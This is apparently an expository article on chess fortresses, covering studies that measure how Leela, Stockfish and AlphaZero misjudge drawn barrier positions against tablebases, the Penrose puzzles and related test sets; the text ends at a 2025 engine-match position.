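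The corner fortress with six White pawns on the h-file has nine pieces, but it is certainly a draw. The pawns can never leave the file because they have nothing to capture, and the Black king never needs to go further than the squares next to h8.

W. E. Rudolph composed a more dramatic example in 1912. Black is ahead by two rooks and a bishop but cannot get past White's chain of pawns. Black can try to open a gap by offering a rook to a White pawn, but White declines and moves the king. The third condition requires only one safe reply, so it holds even if taking the rook would lose.

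In the locked position from the game between Arshak Petrosian and Hazai, White cannot break the wall of pawns with quiet moves, but can sacrifice the queen for a pawn on a5 or e5 to open the position. Analysts have concluded that neither sacrifice gives White winning chances as long as the Black king stays near the centre. The draw label is therefore very likely right, but it depends on the analysis of those two sacrifices as well as on the wall.

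Software can do some of this checking. Eiko Bleicher's program Freezer builds a table for a single type of position after the user restricts where certain pieces may go. A user trying to prove a draw can safely restrict the defender, because a defender who can draw with fewer moves available can also draw with all of them. Restricting the attacker could produce a false draw, since an excluded move might be the one that wins. FinalGen, which Pedro Pérez Romero released in 2012, computes the result of a particular position from scratch if each side has exactly one piece besides its king and pawns.

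Müller and Haworth examined two eight-piece endings of rook against bishop that looked like fortresses and show why such checks matter. In one, from a 1989 game between Tiviakov and Korsunsky, the accepted view was that Black could keep the White king out, and Müller had repeatedly said so himself. Jonathan Hawkins pointed out in 2012 that White could win. One way was to exchange a pair of pawns at the right moment, although this looks like a concession. The exchange leaves six pieces, and the tables show that White is winning. White may need 50 moves to reach a conversion but no more than 41 to reach a winning capture or pawn move, so White can restart the 50-move count before Black can claim a draw.

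In the 2011 game between Gelfand and Ivanchuk, by contrast, FinalGen confirmed that Black had a fortress, but Black could not just move the bishop back and forth on its long diagonal. Putting the bishop on d4 loses in one variation at move 54, but it was the only drawing move at move 68 of the game. Two moves later, the bishop had to leave the diagonal. When the defence depends on single moves like these, a general description of the barrier is not enough to establish the result. According to Lichess, analysts needed about 30 years to establish convincingly that Black had exactly one drawing move in the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov.

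Chess engines could not find a win in either of the rook endings, although only the first had one. An engine's failure to make progress is therefore weak evidence for a fortress. Rybka's estimate of the Petrosian–Hazai position stayed steady, as expected if nothing can break the barrier. But a search of 20 single moves may also find no progress when the bishops need 66 moves to win the knight.

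## Error rates measured against tablebases

In the largest published comparisons of neural-network chess engines with tablebases, researchers at the University of Alberta tested whether an engine's moves preserve the true result. Leela rarely threw away a win or a draw when few pieces remained. In some endings with unequal material, it erred several times as often in drawn positions as in won ones. But an engine playing the stronger side in a fortress can rate the position as an easy win and still never choose a move that changes the result, so these studies provide little evidence about whether the engine's value estimates are right.

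### Leela with three and four pieces

In 2021 Haque and colleagues tested Leela on nine endings. They listed every legal position in each, counted mirror images once, and looked up the result of every move in the Gaviota tables. They left out positions in which every legal move led to the same result, including all positions lost for the side to move. Leela chose one move in each remaining position. They counted a move as a mistake if it made the true result worse, but not if it only delayed a win.

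The test used two snapshots from one training run. The strong network was the run's best up to May 2021, with a self-play rating of 3062. The weak one had received only 60 updates since random play and was rated 1717. Each network played by raw policy, choosing the move with the highest probability without any search, and with tree searches of 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations. Leela used 800 simulations per move in its training games. Running the four settings on the queen-against-queen endgame alone took 30 days.

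The table gives the number of mistakes. The 1,600-simulation figures come from Haque's master's thesis. Capital letters stand for one side's pieces and small letters for the other's, and P is a pawn. For example, KQkr is king and queen against king and rook.

| Ending | Positions | Weak, raw policy | Weak, 400 | Strong, raw policy | Strong, 400 | Strong, 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPk | 8,596 | 390 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
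| KQk | 20,743 | 109 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 175,623 | 12,740 | 3,075 | 36 | 6 |
| KQkr | 1,579,833 | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 | 1 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 | 0 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 | 52 |
| KPkq | 4,320,585 | 449,807 | 46,981 | 6,132 | 13 | 4 |
| KPkr | 5,514,997 | 643,187 | 60,605 | 13,227 | 196 | 26 |

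Across the six four-piece endings, the weak policy, used without search, erred in 10% of positions and the strong policy in 0.23%. With 1,600 simulations, the strong network made 89 mistakes in 20.6 million positions. Training generally helped more than search did. The strong policy made about 48,000 mistakes, while the weak network with 1,600 simulations made about 80,000. In KQkr, search helped more, with 4,011 mistakes for the strong policy and 1,547 for the weak network with 1,600 simulations.

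KQkr also stands out when wins and draws are counted separately. The strong policy erred in 0.15% of the won positions and 2.0% of the drawn ones. Draws made up about 5% of the positions tested but accounted for roughly 1,700 of the 4,011 mistakes. The one mistake that remained after 1,600 simulations was also in a drawn position. When the two sides had the same pieces, the policy erred no more often in draws than in wins. With queen against queen, it erred in 0.30% of wins and 0.03% of draws, and with pawn against pawn, in about 0.44% of each.

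### A harder ending with five pieces

Haque's thesis added one five-piece ending, queen and rook against queen (KQRkq). It has about 122 million legal positions, so Haque drew a random 1% sample and applied the same filters, which left 683,022 wins and 147,694 draws. The strong network made mistakes at these rates:

| Simulations | Won positions | Drawn positions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (raw policy) | 1.14% | 5.19% |
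| 400 | 0.040% | 0.297% |
| 800 | 0.025% | 0.17% |
| 1,600 | 0.011% | 0.105% |

Draws were 18% of the sample and accounted for about half of the raw policy's mistakes. Search reduced the error rates for both draws and wins, but the rate for wins fell proportionally more. The error rate for draws was between four and five times the rate for wins without search, and more than nine times the rate for wins with 1,600 simulations.

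The raw policy's overall error rate on KQRkq was 1.86%, eight times the four-piece average. Haque chose this ending partly because it contains very long wins, some taking 131 single moves, so the result doesn't show that a fifth piece makes endings eight times harder in general.

### Decision depth and rare positions

Haque and colleagues sorted the positions by decision depth to test whether an engine goes wrong more often when the consequences of a move are far away. In a won position, decision depth is the number of single moves to checkmate with best play. In a drawn position, it is the longest distance to checkmate after any losing move. If Black has three losing moves, which allow checkmate in 17, 15 and 15 single moves, the decision depth is 17.

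Distance was a poor predictor of the raw policy's mistakes. The error rate was highest at depths with few positions, even when those depths were shallow. Haque found this inverse relationship between error rate and number of positions in all six four-piece endings and in KQRkq. In KQkr, searching with 400 simulations removed every mistake at shallow depths but left some at greater depths, where the number of positions no longer affected the error rate. In KQkq and KPkq, a few mistakes remained at shallow depths even with search.

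The finding may explain the trouble with KQkr draws without reference to material. Draws are rare in that ending, and a network may play worst in the kinds of position it has seen least. The evidence is indirect, because the study counted the tablebase positions at each depth, while what a network learns depends on how often its training games reached them. A tablebase lists each position once, including many that no sensible game would produce. Haque and colleagues proposed counting the training positions at each depth as future work. Small groups also give noisy rates, since a single mistake among 20 positions is a 5% error rate.

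### Leela and Stockfish compared

*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 on 17 endings: four with three pieces, seven with four, and 1% samples of six with five. The researchers took the true results from the Syzygy tables, set the half-move clock to zero, and defined a mistake as the 2021 study had. Without search, Leela erred in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. The biggest gap between wins and draws was again in KQkr, where Leela erred in 4.6% of the draws and Stockfish in 9.6%, though each erred in less than 1% of the wins. A search of 400 positions greatly reduced both engines' mistakes in the four groups of positions where the researchers tried it, and Leela still made fewer.

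Stockfish has no policy network, so it is unclear what the comparison measures. Sadmine and colleagues refer to Stockfish's "policy" but do not describe how they got a move from it. The obvious way is to evaluate the position after each legal move and choose the move with the best score, which is a search one move deep. If they did something like this, their table compares Leela's policy with Stockfish's evaluation.

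They also capped Stockfish's strength at 2850 Elo, the highest setting the option offered, to match the two engines. The full engine is far stronger, and version 15.1 reached more than 4000 on some rating lists, according to Stockfish. The cap works by converting the chosen rating into a skill level (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247*, 2019). Below full skill, Stockfish is programmed to play a weaker move some of the time. A later version uses a random number to help choose among candidate moves (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817*, 2026). Some of Stockfish's mistakes may therefore have come from the cap and not from its network. Even with the cap, it made no mistakes in 21,959 won positions with a rook against a lone king.

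The study also used a Leela network, which it does not name, that was clearly weaker in these endings than the strong one from 2021. It made 173 mistakes in won positions with a queen against a lone king, an ending the 2021 network played perfectly. Its error rate in KQkr draws was 4.6%, compared with 2.0% in the earlier test.

The two sets of positions also differ. For pawn against pawn, the 2021 study tested 4.7 million positions and the 2023 study 570,000, although both describe their four-piece sets as complete. The later study also appears to have kept positions in which every move gives the same result. It includes a bishop or a knight against a lone king, where every position is a draw, so no move can be a mistake. Such positions lower the error rate without testing skill. Comparing error rates for wins and draws within one study is safer than comparing rates between the two studies.

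### Whether unequal draws are harder

The KQkr and KQRkq results suggest that engines have special difficulty with draws when one side is far ahead in material, which is roughly what one would expect if a network had learned to equate material with winning. However, not all of the ten endings with unequal material in the 2023 study fit this pattern. In the table below, B is a bishop and N a knight, and all rates are for play without search. The KQRkq row comes from Haque's thesis and is for the stronger 2021 network.

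| Ending | Lead in points | Draws among positions tested | Leela, wins | Leela, draws | Stockfish, wins | Stockfish, draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkr | 4 | 5% | 0.79% | 4.60% | 0.96% | 9.65% |
| KRkp | 4 | 26% | 1.17% | 3.14% | 3.56% | 4.12% |
| KQRkq | 5 | 18% | 1.14% | 5.19% | – | – |
| KBNkp | 5 | 25% | 3.36% | 3.55% | 4.34% | 7.50% |
| KQkb | 6 | 24% | 0.38% | 0.24% | 0.11% | 0.38% |
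| KRBkp | 7 | 21% | 1.29% | 1.16% | 0.92% | 1.35% |
| KRNkp | 7 | 21% | 1.78% | 2.19% | 1.49% | 1.77% |
| KQkp | 8 | 14% | 0.82% | 0.94% | 0.46% | 1.47% |
| KQBkp | 11 | 19% | 1.14% | 0.62% | 0.40% | 0.09% |
| KQNkp | 11 | 19% | 1.04% | 0.78% | 0.62% | 0.19% |
| KQRkp | 13 | 3% | 1.14% | 3.44% | 0.26% | 0.54% |

Leela did much worse on draws than on wins in KQkr, KRkp, KQRkq and KQRkp. It did better on draws in KQkb, KRBkp, KQBkp and KQNkp, and about equally well on both in the other three endings. A larger material lead did not make draws harder. With a queen and bishop against a pawn (KQBkp), White is 11 points ahead, and Leela's error rate on draws was about half its rate on wins. Stockfish had a higher error rate on draws than on wins in eight of its ten endings. The exceptions were KQBkp and KQNkp, where the lead is larger than in any other ending except KQRkp.

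The rarity of draws explains some of this, since they are rarest in KQRkp and KQkr, where Leela did poorly. But draws are about equally common in KQRkq and KQBkp, where the results are opposite, and they make up more than a quarter of rook-against-pawn positions. Rook against pawn also comes up often in practical play, so a shortage of training examples doesn't obviously explain its 3.14% error rate.

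A simpler explanation is that some drawing moves are harder to find than others. Most draws with a queen against a bishop are probably positions where the bishop can capture the queen at once or soon. A draw with a rook against a pawn often depends on a race in which only one king move is fast enough. If so, the error rate reflects how difficult the defence is and has little to do with the point count.

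Sadmine and colleagues also tested whether the engines erred more in won positions when White was attacking the weaker side's only remaining pawn. In seven of the eight endings, and in KQRkp, the pawn was under attack in a smaller share of the positions Leela misplayed than of those it played correctly. Stockfish showed the opposite pattern in KQRkp, where the pawn was under attack in 87% of the positions it misplayed and 57.5% of those it played correctly. The researchers called this a cause for concern.

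Both error rates are low. Stockfish made errors in about 0.39% of the KQRkp wins with the pawn under attack and 0.08% of those with the pawn safe. One possible cause is that capturing the last pawn can give stalemate. An engine that prioritizes winning material would make this mistake, but the study doesn't report which moves Stockfish chose.

### Why a wrong value need not cause a wrong move

Move errors are a poor test for fortresses because, in a drawn position, the studies count only losing moves as errors. The weaker side can easily make one by missing its defence. The stronger side has no win to miss, so it errs only if it blunders badly enough to lose. The high error rates in unequal draws therefore probably come mostly from the defender, although neither study separates errors by side.

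The corner fortress, with White's king on g6 and pawn on h6, shows the difference.

| Position | Results of the legal moves | Possible move error | Possible value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop on f1, Black king on h8, White to move | All 13 moves draw | None | Rating it as a White win |
| Bishop on d3, Black king on g8, Black to move | Kh8 draws, Kf8 loses | Black plays Kf8 | Rating it as a White win |
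| Bishop on e1, Black king on h8, White to move | Bc3+ wins, h7 is stalemate | White plays h7 | Rating it as a draw |

A network could give White a 98% chance of winning the first position and still get a perfect score there. The 2021 study would have excluded the position anyway, because all its moves lead to the same result. Haque also tested four-piece endings only if each side had two pieces, reasoning that a lone king rarely has interesting choices. This excluded the whole ending, and with it the simplest and best-known fortress in chess.

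The values may also be better than the policy's mistakes suggest. In 2018 Leela's developers tried correcting the game results in their training data (killrducky, 2018, *TB Rescoring*). Whenever a capture or pawn move left five or fewer pieces and neither side could castle, the server looked up the position in a tablebase. It then changed the recorded result of all the positions leading up to that point to match, and did the same at the next capture or pawn move. A drawn ending that one side had misplayed would therefore still enter the training data as a draw.

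That post describes an earlier training run than the one Haque and colleagues tested. But in January 2023 the engine developer Dietrich Kappe wrote that Leela's data had been corrected in this way "for quite some time". Kappe was replying to Jouni (2023), who noted in the forum thread *Stockfish don't need tablebases. Is reason this?* that the training of one Stockfish network had used six-piece tables and part of the seven-piece set. For Leela, the correction changes the value target but not the policy target. The Alberta studies measured the policy, which this correction affects only indirectly.

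The studies report the network's value for only a few positions. In one position from 2021, White had a pawn against a rook, and the strong network gave a value of 0.91 to the position after a move that only draws. This large error favours the side with less material, so counting pieces cannot explain it. Haque selected the position because the engine had misplayed it, and a single case cannot show how common such errors are.

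Sadmine and colleagues came closer to a systematic measure by using engine evaluations to calculate how much each wrong move lost, in hundredths of a pawn. The average was −408 where only Leela chose a wrong move and 282 where only Stockfish did. They concluded that Leela evaluates its mistaken positions more accurately. The standard deviations, 1,739 and 1,476, were several times the size of the averages. The measure also covers only positions in which one of the engines chose a wrong move, so it leaves out every fortress in which all the moves draw.

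### Testing the value directly

A direct test would compare the raw value with the tablebase result for every drawn position, including those where no move could spoil the draw. This is straightforward for Leela, which has separate outputs for a win, a draw and a loss and should give nearly all the probability to a draw. A tester would have to convert Stockfish's score. Under the scale introduced around version 15.1, a lead of 1.00 means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent, and 0.00 means an almost certain draw. The tester would also have to turn off Stockfish's tablebase access, since recent versions report a score near 200 pawns when they find a tablebase win.

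The results would then need sorting in three ways:

- By material, to see whether the error grows with the stronger side's lead.
- By true result within the same material, to see whether the network gives higher values to wins than to draws when the pieces are identical.
- By how often each kind of position appeared in training, to separate the effect of material from the effect of rarity.

If the network only counts pieces, its error on drawn positions should rise steadily with the material lead. The error should instead rise as draws become rarer if the network was trained on too few examples of them. KQkr and KQRkp cannot distinguish between these explanations, because their draws are rare and also have unequal material. Endings such as KQkb, where material is unequal but draws are fairly common, would be more useful.

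The tester should also set aside positions in which a piece is about to be captured, because misevaluating them is a tactical error, which is different from misjudging a barrier. Tablebases contain many such positions. In KQkr, the side with the rook wins 15.7% of all positions, mainly because it can capture the queen or win it at once.

In 2021, Haque and colleagues listed the accuracy of Leela's value estimates as a subject for future work. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have run the full test on current networks. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines a Leela network on puzzles and measures playing strength in tournaments, where games end once Stockfish's evaluation passes 13 pawns. This rule would score a drawn fortress as a win if Stockfish's evaluation of it passed that threshold.

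*Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) checks networks against exact results in the endings of a rook or a queen against a lone king. The networks were built by hand for the purpose and did not learn from games. The rook network forced checkmate from 62% of positions against one optimal defender, but from only 9% against every possible defence. Measures of skill can therefore differ greatly depending on the defence used, even when the reference is exact.

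The Alberta group found a clear value error in Go, where mathematical methods can solve some endgames exactly. Haque and colleagues report that in one position with a single winning move, the program KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 30% to 34% when the true figure was 100%. It did not find the move in a search of 200,000 positions.

Kappe trained a chess network called Ender only on endgames. In *Leela endgame training?*, Kappe reported that its evaluations of drawn endings had been around 2.5, presumably in pawns, and fell to about 0.2 after a change to the half-move clocks in its training positions. A count of bad moves could easily miss an error of that size.

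## Value estimates tested on fortress positions

Another way to test an engine's value estimate is to give it a known fortress. In March 2017, the Penrose Institute published a fortress position as a public challenge. Google DeepMind later derived much of a test set for AlphaZero from that position.

### The Penrose position

It is White's turn in this position:

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishops | Pawns |
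|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | e2 | – | – | – | a2, b3, c4, c6 |
| Black | a6 | a5 | a4, b5 | e5, f4, g3 | a3, a7, b4, b6, c5 |

Black is ahead by a queen, two rooks, three bishops and a pawn, or 29 points, but only the bishops can move. Black's own pieces hem in the queen and both rooks, every Black pawn is blocked, and the White pawn on c6 keeps the Black king off b7.

All three bishops move on dark squares, while White's king and four pawns stand on light squares, so the bishops cannot give check or capture anything. White's king can always step diagonally to another light square, so White never runs out of safe moves. The position has 17 pieces, far too many for a tablebase, but this argument covers every move Black can make, so the draw is certain.

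White has seven legal moves. The four king moves draw, but the three pawn moves lose because capturing either rook opens Black's position and pushing the c-pawn lets the Black king out through b7.

Engines of the time rated the position as an easy win for Black. ChessBase's *A chess problem holds the key to human consciousness* (2017) reports that Fritz 13 put Black 31.72 pawns ahead and Houdini 5 24.91. Doggers's *Will This Position Help Understand Human Consciousness?* reports that Stockfish 8 put Black 28 ahead after five minutes. None of these engines used a neural network, and all three scores are close to the material count of 29.

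The wrong score would probably not have made White lose. Frederic Friedel, who wrote the ChessBase article, expected an engine playing White to hold the draw easily while evaluating its position as losing, though he had not checked whether very old engines would take a rook. A chess column in Business Standard made the same prediction. Friedel preferred tests in which the engine loses unless it sacrifices material to reach the fortress.

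The Penrose Institute also suggested that White might win. In ChessBase's example of such a win, Black has to move the bishops out of the way while White's king walks up the board to help the c-pawn promote.

When Friedel removed two of the bishops, Fritz 13 found the draw within seconds, even though Black was still 23 points ahead. With only one removed, it did not reach a score of 0.00 in a reasonable time. Peter Kasinski reported in the forum thread *Penrose Puzzle* that the engine Komodo also found the draw immediately with two bishops removed. With one bishop left, Black has far fewer moves, so a search can follow them until positions repeat. The evaluation before search would still have favoured Black heavily.

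### Steingrimsson's altered fortresses

The grandmaster Hedinn Steingrimsson made a more systematic test of this kind with Leela. He had earlier asked other programmers, in *Formal definition of fortresses*, whether a formal definition of a fortress existed, because the usual descriptions only list common features.

For his 2021 paper, *Chess Fortresses, a Causal Test for State of the Art Symbolic [Neuro] Architectures*, Steingrimsson collected fortresses, added or removed pieces, and ran several Leela networks on the resulting positions. According to a summary by Zahavy and colleagues, even the best network did not solve every position with a million simulations on each. In many cases, Leela ran too few simulations of the right move to show that it worked. In others, it chose the right move but still evaluated the position incorrectly. The summary does not give a rate for either failure.

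One of Steingrimsson's fortresses, which Zahavy and colleagues reused in two forms, shows how these failures differ. In the earlier position, White cannot stop a Black pawn on h3 from becoming a queen, so White has to use the remaining moves to build a shelter for the king on g7. An engine that overlooks the shelter will probably choose the wrong move. In the later position, the shelter is ready and Black has the new queen. Black is six points ahead, but the position is a draw because Black cannot keep White's king out of g7. An engine could reach this position and still evaluate it as lost for White.

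Steingrimsson got better results by considering several of Leela's preferred moves instead of only the first, and by taking the engine through a solution in stages. These methods help when the search has explored a good move too little, but the better results do not show that the network's value for the finished fortress was right.

### The 53 positions and how they were scored

Zahavy and colleagues tested value estimates directly with what they called the Penrose set. Its 53 positions come from these sources:

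| Source | Positions |
|---|---|
| The 2017 Penrose position and variations on it | 17 |
| A second position by Penrose and variations on it | 12 |
| Blocked positions that the researchers composed, in six families | 18 |
| Positions from Guid and Bratko | 5 |
| A position from Steingrimsson | 1 |

The labels come from human argument and analysis, not from tablebases. Only one position has as few as seven pieces, a 1953 composition by P. Pechenkin in which two knights and a pawn hold out against a queen and a pawn. Many of the other labels are still secure because the barrier is simple enough for a complete argument like the one for the Penrose position. Others depend on particular moves. In one version of the Petrosian–Hazai game, when White tries to open the board, Black has to sacrifice a pawn to seal it again. If such a label were wrong, the test would count a correct estimate as an error.

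The engine had to estimate the result for the side to move on a scale where 0 is a loss, 0.5 a draw and 1 a win. Its estimate after search counted as correct if it was within 0.25 of the true result. The researchers also tried a stricter limit of 0.1, but their main results use 0.25. With the 0.25 limit, an estimate of 0.74 is correct for a drawn position, although it could mean a 48% chance of winning and a 52% chance of a draw. For Stockfish, a borderline result also depends on how the tester converts its score to this scale.

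The rule applies to the searched value, so a correct answer does not show that the network recognised the fortress. The search may have found the draw despite poor raw values, as Fritz did when it had only one bishop to consider.

A bigger problem is that 46 of the 53 positions are draws. Of the rest, five are wins for the side to move and two are losses. A program that gave every position a value of 0.5 would therefore score 87%. The seven decisive positions are a check on this, but they have little effect on the total score.

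### What AlphaZero and Stockfish scored

Zahavy and colleagues trained AlphaZero in a full setup and in a faster one that used less compute. They compared the fully trained version with Stockfish 8, which has a handwritten evaluation function; Stockfish 15, which uses a neural network; and Crystal 4.1, a version of Stockfish with code for detecting fortresses. The other engines ran at full strength on 16 processor threads.

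| Engine | Shorter search | Solved | Longer search | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, fast training | 1 million simulations | 3.64% | – | – |
| AlphaZero, full training | 1 million simulations | 40.88% | 100 million simulations | 45.28% |
| Stockfish 8 | 2 minutes | 30.44% | 20 minutes | 32.23% |
| Stockfish 15 | 2 minutes | 42.3% | 20 minutes | 56.6% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 2 minutes | 54.48% | 20 minutes | 58.49% |

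With the longer searches, AlphaZero solved 24 positions, Stockfish 15 solved 30 and Crystal solved 31. All three did much worse than a program that always predicts a draw. The engines must therefore have given confident but wrong values to many drawn positions.

The two AlphaZero solve rates that people are most likely to compare, 3.64% and 45.28%, come from versions that differ in both training and search. Training seems to account for nearly all of the gap. With a million simulations, full training raised the solve rate from 3.64% to 40.88%. A hundred times as much search then added only 4.4 percentage points, or about two positions.

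Full training used batches of 4,096 positions instead of 1,024, so over 1.6 million training steps the network trained on about 6.6 billion positions instead of 1.6 billion. The positions were also more varied. Both setups drew training examples from a store of up to a million recent positions. The full setup kept a random 10% of each game's positions, while the fast setup kept them all, so the full setup's store covered about ten times as many games. The fully trained program played about as well against Stockfish 8 as the original AlphaZero, and the fast version was much weaker.

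The comparison is imperfect. A score of 3.64% matches two correct answers out of 55, but no whole number out of 53, so the researchers may have used a slightly different version of the set for that run. They also fully trained only one standard AlphaZero. Still, the gain is far too large for two extra positions to explain.

The full training did not include these puzzles, so AlphaZero's values here improved through something it learned from ordinary self-play. The solve rate does not show what it learned. It could have become better at recognizing barriers, or more inclined to predict draws in closed positions generally. Separate solve rates for the drawn and decisive positions would help distinguish these explanations.

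The set also provides less independent evidence than the percentages suggest. Seventeen positions share the 2017 Penrose barrier, so an engine that handles that barrier correctly could gain up to 32 percentage points from a single idea. And because the researchers chose positions that confuse engines, the solve rates are a poor measure of how often an engine misjudges fortresses in normal games.

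### Changing a few pieces

The families of similar positions are more informative when compared one pair at a time. Zahavy and colleagues comment on many of the positions, based on a web version of Stockfish that was not running at full strength. Their comments on variations of the 2017 Penrose position, all of which are draws, are summarised below. The lead is Black's material advantage in points.

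| Black's pieces, besides the king and the original five pawns | Lead | Stockfish's evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Three rooks, one bishop | 19 | Correct |
| Three rooks, two bishops | 22 | Black winning |
| Three rooks, three bishops | 25 | Black winning |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop | 23 | Correct |
| Queen, two rooks, two bishops | 26 | Wrong |
| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, three extra pawns | 26 | Correct |
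| Queen, two rooks, one bishop, four extra pawns | 27 | Wrong |

The number of bishops explains these results better than the researchers' suggestion that engines misjudge positions once the material lead passes some threshold. A threshold in points does not fit, because Stockfish was wrong at 22 points and right at 23, and at 26 it was right about one position and wrong about another. Each free bishop gives Black many more moves for the search to examine, whereas the three extra pawns stand one behind another on the f-file, where only the front one can advance.

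The fourth pawn is an exception. It stands behind the other three and cannot move at first, so it adds a point of material but almost nothing to the immediate search. Material may have been the deciding factor there. However, the comments give only searched values, not the network's raw value, so they cannot show how much of each error came from the network.

Material affects which side Stockfish favours. In another variation, the researchers removed Black's queen and gave White three light-squared bishops. Black was 12 points ahead, and Stockfish correctly evaluated the position as a draw. When they gave White nine bishops instead, White was six points ahead and Stockfish evaluated the position as winning for White. Neither side can make progress in either position, because White's bishops control only light squares and Black's control only dark ones.

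Some pairs work the other way round, with the same material and different results. In the second Penrose position, White has a king on a1 and five pawns. Black's king is in the opposite corner, on a8, with a knight on b8, three light-squared bishops and five pawns. White's pawns all stand on dark squares, and they help to shut in most of Black's pieces. The result depends on which bishops are present:

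| Black's bishops | Black's lead in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| b7, c8 and e6 | 12 | Draw |
| b7 and c8 | 9 | White wins |
| b7 and e6 | 9 | Black wins |

The bishop on e6 is the only one that can move freely. Without it, White's king can cross the board and capture two pawns, and White can promote a pawn. The bishop on c8 blocks the way out for Black's king. Without it, Black can move the b7 bishop to a8, after which Black's king escapes and Black wins.

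The last two positions have the same pieces and differ only in the square of one bishop, but White wins the first and Black wins the second. A network that only counted pieces would give both the same value, as it would for the two corner positions with the bishop on f1 and on e1, whose results are closer together. Zahavy and colleagues found that Stockfish easily found White's winning plan in the first position, despite the nine-point deficit.

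The Petrosian–Hazai game provides two positions in which White gains material but the result worsens. In the first, Black has just offered the queen. Material is still equal, and the researchers label the position a win for White, who should decline the offer. If White takes the queen and Black recaptures, White is six points ahead, but the position is a draw.

Stockfish can also make the opposite error and evaluate a win as a draw. It did this in one variation of the second Penrose position, where White has a knight on b6 and is nine points behind. The knight prevents the fortress, and White wins by capturing Black's pawns on the other side of the board.

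In a variation of the first position, White is 26 points behind in material but can force checkmate in five moves by pushing a pawn to d6. Stockfish rated the position better for Black before the pawn move and winning for White immediately after it. No piece was captured, so the change in evaluation came entirely from what the search found.

Zahavy and colleagues did not publish AlphaZero's value for each position, but their set includes related positions on which those values could be compared. In one family of positions, the barrier stays the same and White has one, four or nine light-squared bishops, for a material lead of 3, 12 or 27 points. All three positions are draws, so if AlphaZero's raw value rose steadily with the number of bishops, that would be good evidence that it followed material.

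### The raw values in two positions

The researchers published the network's raw values for the moves in two positions from the set. Both are draws with White to move, and Black has far more material in each. The network came from the fast setup, which solved almost none of the positions in the set after search.

The first position matches the second Penrose position, where White can play only Kb1 or Kb2 and both moves draw. Zahavy and colleagues read the raw values as predicting a White win after either move, and the searched values as correctly predicting a draw. The other is the 2017 Penrose position. They again read the raw values as predicting a White win, but the searched values as predicting a White loss, and both predictions are wrong.

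Black is 12 points ahead in the first position and 29 in the second, so a network that counted material should err in Black's favour rather than predict a White win. Counting material also would not easily explain why the network would favour White before search and Black after it, because Black keeps an enormous lead in every line that the search is likely to examine. If the researchers' reading is right, these two errors are evidence against the material explanation and fit the idea that the positions were too unlike the network's training games. Quanta Magazine (2023) similarly described AlphaZero's trouble with Penrose-style puzzles as a blind spot for problems it had never seen.

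That conclusion depends on whose viewpoint the charts use. AlphaZero's network estimates the expected result for the side to move, so after a White move its output is Black's expected result, and the sign must be reversed to give White's. If the researchers plotted the raw values, the apparent predictions of White wins would be predictions of Black wins, which is the error we would expect from the material balance.

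The paper's wording suggests that Zahavy and colleagues did reverse the sign. For a second network in the same charts, which had practised from the puzzle positions, they report that both raw and searched values show a loss for White's mistakes in the 2017 position. Without the reversal, the raw values would be from Black's viewpoint and would show a win.

But there is some reason for doubt. In the 2017 position, the raw and searched values favor opposite sides, and an unreversed sign would be a simple explanation. The values also disagree in a puzzle from the researchers' separate Challenge set, in which White can draw only by capturing a rook with the knight. For White's other moves, the raw values appear to predict a win and the searched values a loss. Reversing the sign would make the two agree there as well.

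Two moves later in that puzzle, Black is about to promote a pawn and only one king move saves White. The researchers interpret the raw values as predicting a White win after every move. White has a bishop and three pawns against four pawns, a two-point lead, so this error could come from counting material even if the chart does use White's viewpoint.

The published raw values for the fortress positions are weak evidence against the idea that the network's evaluations simply reflect material. The evidence is weak because it covers only two positions, both chosen for display, and a network with much less training than the full AlphaZero.

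*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) shows a fortress position in which a newer network, CF-240M, finds the only drawing move, Kg7, and evaluates the position as drawn. This is one of several examples chosen to show the network's strengths, so we can't infer from it how often the network gets both the move and the value right.

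## Fortresses in games between Leela and Stockfish

Leela and Stockfish have played several 100-game finals against each other, and occasionally one engine rates a position as a draw while the other rates it as a win. These disagreements provide evidence on whether a large network judges fortresses better than a small network with a deep search. In several games, Leela correctly rated a fortress as a draw when Stockfish rated it as a win. But Leela has also rated positions as nearly equal and then lost them, and nobody appears to have counted how often each happens.

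### Why a large network might do better

When chess enthusiasts ran both engines on a position from 2025, Leela examined about 20,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 34 million, though on different computers. Leela is slower because its networks are large. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 191 million parameters.

Leela's extra computation on each position could matter because a barrier involves the whole board. One open file or unguarded square can turn a draw into a win, so a network has to combine information about squares that are far apart. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* argues that convolutional networks, the kind AlphaZero used, are poorly suited to this because each layer combines only nearby squares. A transformer can relate every square to every other in each layer. Monroe and colleagues' version also adjusts these relations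 to the position, since distant squares affect each other less when fixed pawns close the board.

A large network also has more room for rare patterns. Learning to recognise rare fortresses reduces the training loss so little that a small network may reach a lower loss by using its capacity on common positions. But networks differ in design as well as size. Leela gained more than 100 Elo points when Monroe and colleagues replaced a convolutional network of 195 million parameters with their slightly smaller transformer, so such a change in design may also affect how well a network recognises fortresses.

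### The queen sacrifice of April 2025

On 8 April 2025, Stockfish had White against Leela in an online match and reached this position after 47 moves. It is Black's turn.

| | King | Queen | Rooks | Bishop | Knight | Pawns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | b1 | g2 | g1, h1 | – | f5 | a2, b3, c4, d5, e4, h5 |
| Black | g8 | d7 | g7 | d8 | h7 | a3, b4, c5, d6, e5, g5, h6 |

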